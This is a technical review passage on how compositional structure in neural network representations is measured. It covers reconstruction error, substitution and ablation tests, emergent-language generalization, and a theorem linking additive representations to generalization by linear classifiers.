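The classifiers in the SPINN experiment were not part of SPINN, so the result shows what a new reader can get from the vectors, not what the encoder's original output layers used. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which tested seven large language models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They trained a decoder to recover a whole sentence from the model's vector for the full stop at the end. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was perfectly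 accurate on reconstructions that used the roles subject, verb and object. For more complex sentences, it was often much more accurate on reconstructions than on the real vectors. They take this as a sign that the models realise the structure imperfectly and that the fit removes noise. But a new decoder can learn to read information that the language model never uses.

They therefore repeated the test inside one model, GPT-OSS-20b. It had to solve arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predict the output of short programs, and rewrite sentences, for example in the passive. At all 25 layers, they replaced the model's vectors for the tokens of each problem with reconstructions, leaving only the fixed text of the prompt unchanged. The model then generated its answer from these vectors, and its behaviour remained largely the same. Because the language model itself processed the reconstructions,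 this result is much better evidence than the experiment with full stops that the network uses the structure.

The result does not show which structure the network uses, because a rich set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. If a network encodes only positions from the left, roles based on positions from both ends fit it just as well, because the fit can assign the same vector to every role with the same position from the left. McCoy and colleagues suggest removing distinctions from the roles until the accuracy drops, but they did not do so. They also tested only the finished vectors, not how the network computes them.

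### Changing a single part

A reconstruction can pass the substitution test even if the network doesn't use some of the reconstruction's parts. If a network represents both colour and shape but the decoder outputs only the shape, its output stays the same whether or not the colour vectors are right. To test whether the decoder uses colour, the evaluator has to change the colour in the representation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

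An additive description predicts how to make such a change. For letter sequences with positions from the left, it implies

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ,

where each sequence stands for its vector. Subtracting QS and adding VS replaces an initial Q with a V and leaves the other letters alone. In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues made edits based on this property. In one of their examples, the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the edit moves "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective. The network then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

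Soulos and colleagues used a similar method in 2019 on a recurrent network that carried out SCAN commands with 98.5 percent accuracy. With hand-made roles they reached a substitution accuracy of at most 44 percent, so they trained a second network to choose a mixture of 50 roles for each word, which raised the accuracy to 94.8 percent. A network that chooses roles after reading other words can pass information about those words through the mixture, much as a flexible composition function can. Restricting each word to a single role and refitting the vectors limits this, and the accuracy was still 92.4 percent. When they replaced the vector for one word-and-role pair with the vector for another, the network's output changed as their description predicted, which a vacuous fit would give no reason to expect.

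### Structure in the network's components

A network can have additive representations without separate components for each part. Suppose it encodes colour as c and shape as s, each either 0 or 1, and represents an object as (c + s, c − s). This is the sum of a colour vector (c, c) and a shape vector (s, −s), so the error is zero. But deleting either coordinate loses information about both colour and shape. Conversely, a network could detect the positions of two light switches with separate components and then combine the results into an exclusive-or, which can't be written as a sum of one vector per switch.

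*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looks for separate components directly. In one of its tasks, a network sees four images, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. In the fourth, one of these conditions fails. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately or compare each image with a memorised template for the combination.

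After training, they froze the weights and learned a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while leaving a subnetwork that could still judge "inside". They then made two comparisons.

1. The subnetwork alone should do better on images that differ in "inside" than on images that differ in "touching".
2. The full network without this subnetwork (the ablated network) should show the opposite difference.

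The experiments used two image networks, ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and a small BERT that had to check, for example, whether the subject and the verb were both singular. The subnetworks passed in all 16 combinations of network type, task and condition. After ablation, the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of them. For example, ResNet50 seemed to have separate components for both conditions when the task combined "inside" with the number of shapes, but not when it combined "inside" with "touching".

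The first comparison was weak evidence. Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and also found subnetworks that computed one condition and not the other. A mask selects from millions of weights, so it can create a function that the network never learned. Ablation helped distinguish these subnetworks from learned ones. Removing the subnetwork from an untrained ResNet50 reduced its accuracy to chance on everything, and in BERT it often produced the opposite of the expected pattern. But three of the six results for the trained ResNet50 were not significantly different from those for untrained networks, including both results for "inside" and "touching".

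The control may still be too lenient. Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings, such as the layer at which masking starts, to maximise the expected difference after ablation in each trained network. They reused these settings for the untrained networks instead of running a separate search. Even so, the results are reasonable evidence that some trained networks compute some conditions separately. A reconstruction error cannot provide such evidence, because it is computed only from the vectors and not from the weights that produce them.

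### Whether effects on behaviour add up

The October 2026 study by Ma and colleagues measures composition after the vector has passed through the rest of the model. The features add up inside the vector, but their effects on the output may not add up. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, and having both adds nothing. The behaviour has strength 0 when neither feature is present and strength 1 in the other three cases. An additive description leaves a third of this variation unexplained, even though the vector is exactly the sum of its features.

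For each prompt, Ma and colleagues drew 384 subsets of the 16 features to keep and measured the strength of the behaviour, g(S), for every subset S. They approximated it by

g(S) ≈ a₀ + the sum of aᵢ over all features i in S,

and defined the additivity residual as the mean squared error of the best such approximation divided by the variance of g(S). This is the share of interaction in an analysis of variance, with behaviour in place of the representation. They fitted the numbers aᵢ on 256 of the subsets and calculated the error on the other 128.

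From early to late layers, the residual fell in eight of nine comparisons, but it also fell in eight of nine for the randomly rotated vectors. Part of the improvement therefore comes from having less computation left between the altered vector and the output. If that computation were linear apart from a constant, the residual would be zero for any choice of features.

At a given layer, the comparison with rotations is fairer because removing random subsets of the rotated vectors changes the model's vector by the same amount, on average, as removing random subsets of the features. The learned features always had the lower residual, but the margin varied widely. In Mistral-7B, the residual for choosing between gendered pronouns was 2.4 percent with the learned features and 14.1 percent with rotated ones. For comparing numbers, it was 6.5 and 6.6 percent, respectively.

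A few dominant features could account for part of the advantage. If only one of the 16 features affects a behaviour, the behaviour has two values, and an additive formula fits any two values perfectly. A low residual would then show that the behaviour depends on one feature, not that several features combine additively. A rotation spreads that feature over many vectors, so the behaviour takes many intermediate values and any nonlinearity shows up in the residual.

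Larger interventions were much less additive. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions, vectors meant to push the model towards better answers, at 16 different layers. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The sum of the separate effects left 64 percent of the variation between combinations unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39 percent.

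They also checked whether autoencoders that reconstruct vectors more accurately have features with more additive effects. Across six autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, they recorded how often the additive formula wrongly predicted whether removing a set of features would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The correlation between the frequency of these mistakes and the reconstruction error was between −0.11 and −0.01 for the three behaviours tested. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, like tree reconstruction error, measures how close a sum comes to a vector, although no evaluator supplies the parts. In this experiment, that closeness barely helped predict the parts' combined effect on the output.

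## Reconstruction error and generalization to new combinations

If a network represents a red square as the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square, one might expect it to handle red squares even when its training data contained none. Researchers test this expectation in three ways, which differ in where the combination is missing, and call success in any of them generalization.

| Test | The combination is missing from | The test succeeds if |
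|---|---|---|
| Prediction | the fit of the part vectors | the fitted vectors predict the model's representation |
| Placement | the model's training | the model gives the combination a representation that fits the pattern |
| Reading | the training of the listener or classifier | the listener or classifier names the right parts |

### Prediction, placement and reading

Prediction can succeed for a combination that the model was trained on. Suppose a network trained on all four objects places the red circle at (0, 0), the red square at (0, 2), the blue circle at (2, 0) and the blue square at (2, 2). Part vectors fitted to the other three objects predict the red square exactly. A second network of the same design, trained without red squares, may represent those three objects just as the first does and still place its first red square at (2, 2), the same point as the blue square, because every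 square in its training was blue. The leave-one-out test by Guo and colleagues tests only prediction, because they left combinations out of their own fit but not out of the language models' training.

A classifier can also get a combination wrong even when the model has placed it correctly. Suppose a model places the blue circle at (0, 0), the blue square at (2, 0) and the red circle at (−2, 1). It places the red square at (0, 1), exactly where the additive pattern requires. A linear shape classifier trained on the other three objects puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest circle and the nearest square, which is halfway between the two blue objects. Only objects with a first coordinate above 1 are then classified as squares, so the red square is classified as a circle. A boundary based on the first coordinate plus twice the second would separate the shapes correctly, since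 this sum is 2 for both squares and 0 for both circles. But that boundary would lie closer to the training examples, so training does not produce it.

Classifiers can also identify an object's parts correctly when its representation is in the wrong place. In the first network's layout, a colour classifier can have its boundary where the first number is 1, and a shape classifier where the second number is 1. If a network places its first red square at (−3, 7) instead of (0, 2), both classifiers still name the right parts, but the best additive description of the four objects has an average error of about 1.5.

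### Andreas's reference game

In 2019 Andreas compared tree reconstruction error with how well the listener read messages in a game between two recurrent networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees two objects, each with two attributes such as a colour and a shape, and sends a message of four letters from an alphabet of 16. The listener sees only the message and must name the attributes of both objects. Both networks receive a reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and a fraction of 1 for a partly correct one.

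He trained 100 speaker–listener pairs from different random starting weights. In each run, he held out a third of the possible object pairs from training. Because letters are discrete, he used reinforcement learning, with 500 updates on 256 examples each. After training, he measured the reward on training and held-out pairs, and the reconstruction error of the speaker's messages under linear composition. The generalization gap is the training reward minus the held-out reward.

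| Speaker–listener pairs | Correlation of error with gap | Correlation of error with reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Only those with a held-out reward above 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Languages with a lower error therefore had a smaller gap, as advocates of compositionality would hope, but they also earned less.

A speaker that sends the same message whatever it sees has zero reconstruction error, as does any fully collapsed representation. Its listener can only make the same guess every time, so the reward is low on both familiar and held-out object pairs, and the gap between them is close to zero. If enough speakers do this, error correlates positively with both the gap and the reward, even if it is unrelated to either among the speaker-listener pairs that do communicate. Andreas attributes the correlation with reward largely to such strategies.

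Low rewards also limit the gap directly, since a pair with a training reward of 0.2 can't have a gap of more than 0.2, however badly it handles new scenes. If the goal is a system that works on new combinations, the held-out reward matters more than the gap, because making a system worse on familiar scenes also closes the gap.

The second row of the table excludes the worst failures. Judging by the reported significance levels, roughly 30 to 40 of the 100 pairs met the threshold. A constant message can hardly earn a reward above 0.5, so it does not explain the correlations in this group. Messages that leave out only some of the information might explain them. For example, a speaker that always omits one of the four attributes can still earn a fair reward, and its messages are easier to rebuild because they depend on fewer attributes. Testing this would require comparing languages that transmit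 the same amount of information.

### Two languages and the scale of the error

Andreas also picked out two languages with very different errors and similar rewards.

| Language | Reconstruction error | Training reward | Held-out reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.30 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| B | 2.96 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

A successful fit to four-letter messages never has an average error above 4, because the evaluator can always set every primitive embedding to zero. The reconstruction is then all zeros and misses a single 1 in each of the four rows of the grid, so its distance from any message is exactly 4. An error of 4.30 is therefore higher than a successful fit would produce, even though two four-letter messages can be up to 8 apart.

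The paper does not explain the excess. Either gradient descent did not reach the best fit for language A, or the calculation included more than four letters, such as an end-of-message symbol. In both cases, the reported fit is hardly better than a reconstruction that contains no information about the message.

Language B has a clearly lower error, but repeated letters alone could produce it. If one letter filled three quarters of all positions, a reconstruction that repeated that letter four times for every scene would have an average error of 2. Andreas does not report a shuffled baseline, which would show how much of the difference between A and B comes from composition.

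### Whether generalization requires a low error

Andreas concludes from these languages that a low error is "by no means" necessary for good generalization. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that a language with a much higher error can generalize about as well as one with a lower error. Neither language generalizes very well, since both lose more than a fifth of their training reward on new scenes.

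The game may allow a language to generalize without composing colours and shapes, because the held-out items are pairs of objects. Unless Andreas removed every pair that contains a certain object, each object appears in training with other partners. A speaker could therefore give every object an arbitrary two-letter name, with nothing in common between the names of a red circle and a red square, and describe a pair by joining the two names. The listener would be able to interpret a new pair once it had learned both names. The reconstruction error would still be high, because the derivations divide each object into its attributes. Holding out every scene with a red square would be a much harder test for such a language.

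*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that compositionality is not necessary for generalization. In its games, too, the listener had to reconstruct the speaker's input. When the set of possible inputs was large enough, the networks developed languages that could describe new combinations, but the languages' compositionality did not correlate with their ability to generalize. Some languages with low compositionality scores generalized well.

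These scores came from measures based on disentanglement, not from reconstruction error. Tests on artificial codes, described in the section on composition functions, showed that disentanglement measures miss several kinds of regular code that tree reconstruction error detects. Some of the languages that Chaabouni and colleagues classed as non-compositional may therefore have followed a rule that their measures missed. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists both their study and Andreas's among reports of generalization without "even weak notions of compositionality". Neither study's measurements can establish that, because a high error or a low disentanglement score rules out only the regularities that the measure can detect.

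### Whether a low error is sufficient or helpful

The constant message shows that a low error is not sufficient for generalization. A check for lost information would exclude collapsed languages like this one, but not the regular artificial codes, which preserve all information about colour and shape. A neural listener generalized poorly on most of these codes despite their low reconstruction error. A regular code helps a listener generalize only if the listener can learn the rule from the available examples.

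More compositional languages may still be useful because new learners pick them up more easily. Chaabouni and colleagues found this even when the learners had a different architecture from the original networks. They conclude that a compositional language is more likely to survive once it has arisen by chance, but that the pressure to generalize does not by itself produce one.

In two experiments, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*) found that non-compositional languages sometimes matched or outperformed compositional ones, both in generalization and in how fast the networks acquired them. According to *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), Kharitonov and Baroni controlled the languages directly, and their listener had to produce a transformed version of the input instead of the input itself.

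This difference in task can explain the disagreement. Suppose a speaker describes two light switches and the listener has to say whether their positions differ. A language with one letter for each switch is compositional with respect to the switches, but the listener still has to learn exclusive-or. A language with one letter for "same" and one for "different" gives the listener the answer. If the listener has to name both positions, the language with one letter per switch is better. A low error is therefore most likely to help when the evaluator's derivations divide the input into the parts the listener has to report, as they do in Andreas's game.

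### Parts answered correctly and the whole answered wrongly

Held-out accuracy depends on how new the held-out items are, so an average can be misleading. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, November 2026) shows this by testing meta-learning for compositionality, a training method that Lake and Baroni had presented as evidence that ordinary networks can generalize systematically. In each task, the network receives 14 example phrases from an invented language, with their translations into sequences of colours. It must then translate new phrases without changing its weights.

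A transformer trained this way was right on 95.2 percent of 2,000 new phrases. But of the 200 languages these phrases came from, 178 used a combination of three rule forms that also occurred in training, and only one contained a new form. Most of the test therefore required the transformer to put new words into familiar structures.

Willkomm and colleagues then built languages with a rule f that reverses the order of its two arguments and a rule g that keeps it. The 14 examples demonstrated each rule and both ways of combining the two. The phrases stayed within the lengths and rule forms used in training. In one version, they asked the transformer to translate a phrase that applies f, then g, then f again. When they posed the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, the transformer answered both correctly in 98.8 percent of cases. It never translated the whole phrase correctly,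 and in 80.5 percent of cases it gave the answer for f applied three times.

These are failures of behaviour, and Willkomm and colleagues did not examine the network's internal vectors, although they regard recovering a grammar from those vectors as stronger evidence. The results therefore do not show whether the network represents the two rules in an orderly way. They matter for reconstruction error because its correlation with held-out accuracy is only as informative as the held-out items.

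### Zero-shot learning

Zero-shot learning tests reading on natural images. The classifier must recognise classes for which it has no training images, using only a list of each class's attributes. A bird species it has not seen is then a new combination of familiar features, such as wing colours and beak shapes.

Sylvain and colleagues compared image networks trained by several methods, including ordinary classification, variational autoencoders, and methods that match small patches of an image to the whole. They trained each network only on images from the dataset under test, because a large outside collection might include the classes that were meant to be new. They then froze each network and trained a second one to place images and attribute lists in a common space, where each image receives the label of the nearest class.

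They measured compositionality as the ratio of the reconstruction error for the true attributes to the error for random ones. If compositionality helps generalization, a lower ratio should go with higher accuracy.

| Dataset | Content | Correlation of ratio with accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | bird species | −0.90 |
| AwA2 | animals | −0.60 |
| SUN | scenes | −0.30 |

Low error was associated with poor performance in Andreas's game, but here a low ratio is associated with good performance. This is probably because dividing by the random error corrects for scale and collapse.

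Sylvain and colleagues say the result for SUN is weak because its attributes are averaged over all images of a class and may not apply to a particular one. The relationship is strongest for CUB, whose attributes describe visible features.

The correlations do not show that additive structure caused the better accuracy. A network that encodes attributes more strongly will have both a lower ratio and better accuracy, whether or not the attributes combine by addition. Another measure, which does not involve composition, is how well a simple classifier can locate a bird's beak, tail and other parts in the network's local features. It also predicted accuracy on CUB, with a correlation of 0.73.

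Another problem is that CUB has more attributes (312) than species (200). If every image of a species has the same attribute list, an additive fit can give each species almost any vector, even if species with similar attributes have unrelated vectors. If the random attributes also differ from image to image, the ratio mainly measures how closely images of the same species cluster, as it does with any shuffle that breaks up groups of similar vectors. AwA2 also has more attributes than classes, while SUN has far fewer attributes than classes and has the weakest correlation.

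### When linear classifiers require additive representations

A February 2026 theorem by Uselis and colleagues gives conditions under which generalization does require additive representations. It concerns linear classifiers that take a fixed network's representations as input, and comes from the image-model study whose additivity measurements appeared in the section on derivations.

The theorem assumes k attributes with two values each, so there are 2^k combinations. Each attribute has its own linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. In one version of the theorem, the classifiers may train on any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half. In the other, they train on one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, the first version uses 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the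 second uses 11. With only colour and shape, the classifiers in both versions train on any three of the four objects.

Uselis and colleagues then impose three requirements.

1. *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some region of the representation space makes the classifiers return exactly that combination. Three two-valued attributes need at least three dimensions for this, because three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions and there are eight combinations.
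2. *Transferability*: whichever permitted set the classifiers train on, they read all 2^k combinations correctly.
3. *Stability*: training on a different permitted set does not change the probabilities that the classifiers assign.

If a network meets all three conditions, its representations are exactly additive, and the vectors for changes in different attributes are at right angles.

The proof is short for coloured shapes. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples, gradient descent turns it towards the boundary with the widest margin. With suitable scaling, the examples closest to this boundary score +1 on the square side and −1 on the circle side.

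Suppose the shape classifier is trained on both circles and the blue square. The blue square is the only square, so it must be the one closest to the decision boundary, and it scores +1. If the red square replaces it in training, the red square scores +1 for the same reason. By stability the two classifiers are the same, so both squares score exactly +1, and by a similar argument both circles score −1. The shape score therefore does not depend on colour, and likewise the colour score does not depend on shape.

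When the training set is both circles and the blue square, the widest margin lies across the shortest line from the blue square to the segment between the circles. Suppose this line ended anywhere on that segment other than the blue circle. Following it would then make the colour score redder. When the training set is both squares and the blue circle, the shortest line runs from the blue circle to the segment between the squares. By stability, this line has the same length as the first and the opposite direction, so following it would make the colour score bluer. But no point between the squares has a bluer score than the blue circle, so the first line must end at the blue circle.

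The same reasoning applies to the red objects, so changing a circle into a square adds the same vector for both colours. This is the condition for zero error under addition. The vector does not change the colour score, so it is at right angles to the direction of the colour classifier. Changing an object's colour moves its representation along the classifier's direction.

Additivity alone does not ensure that classifiers generalize to new combinations. In the earlier example, the red square is placed correctly but misclassified. Changing the shape adds (2, 0) and changing blue to red adds (−2, 1), and these vectors are not at right angles. Tree reconstruction error measures additivity but not the angle between such vectors. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse of their theorem. If the representations are additive and the changes are at right angles, classifiers trained on any permitted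 set label every combination correctly and are the same whichever set is used.

The proof relies heavily on stability. Without it, each representation only has to lie somewhere in the right region. Uselis and colleagues construct examples that linear classifiers label perfectly even though an additive description accounts for as little as 32 percent of the variation. They call exact stability an idealisation, since retraining a real classifier on other data always changes its probabilities somewhat.

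### Measurements on image models

Uselis and colleagues examined how close real networks come to this ideal by comparing the additivity scores of their CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models with accuracy on new combinations. One of their three datasets shows 68 computer-generated animal characters against 64 backgrounds, in three sizes and three textures. They trained a linear classifier for each attribute on 10 percent of the combinations and tested it on another 10 percent.

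On all three datasets, the models with more additive representations had more accurate classifiers on new combinations. A CLIP network with random weights scored low on both additivity and accuracy. The trend held for training sets containing anywhere from 0.1 percent to more than 99 percent of the combinations, although it flattened where nearly all models were close to perfect.

The changes in different attributes were also nearly perpendicular to each other. The average absolute cosine between them (0 for an exact right angle) was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the network with random weights. The trained models are thus much closer to the theorem's geometry than the untrained one, but two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would be closer still, with an average of about 0.03.

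The correlation between additivity and accuracy supports the theorem less than it may seem to. Uselis and colleagues measure additivity only in the directions that the classifiers use. A classifier that has failed to learn an attribute uses directions that are mostly unrelated to it, which can lower both the additivity score and the accuracy. The theorem also covers only attributes with two values, and their analysis extends it without proof to attributes with up to 68.

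The combinations were new to the classifiers but not necessarily to the image models, which had already trained on large collections of pictures. The experiment therefore tests whether classifiers can read the attributes of new combinations from a model's representations, but not where the model would place combinations it had never seen. The theorem has the same limit, because it assumes that the network is fixed and only the classifiers are retrained. Uselis and colleagues did train networks from scratch on artificial data, and additivity and right angles emerged more clearly as the number of attributes grew.

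### Why the theorem is compatible with the reference game

Language A in Andreas's game has a high reconstruction error and still scores 0.61 on new scenes. This does not contradict a proof that generalization requires additive representations, because the theorem applies only to perfect accuracy on every combination, for every permitted training set and with stable probabilities. Language A is far from perfect, and Andreas measured it after training on a single set of scenes.

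Another difference is that the theorem concerns linear classifiers, while Andreas's listener is a recurrent network trained together with its speaker. Such a listener can map irregular messages to compositional vectors. For example, it could learn an arbitrary two-letter name for every object and turn each name into the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

Uselis and colleagues handle nonlinear readers by counting all layers before the last linear one as part of the network that produces the representations. In the game, their theorem would then apply to the vectors in the listener's final hidden layer. A listener that met all the theorem's requirements would need additive vectors there, even if the speaker's messages had a high reconstruction error. Andreas computed the error only for the messages, so his experiment doesn't show how the listeners represented the objects.
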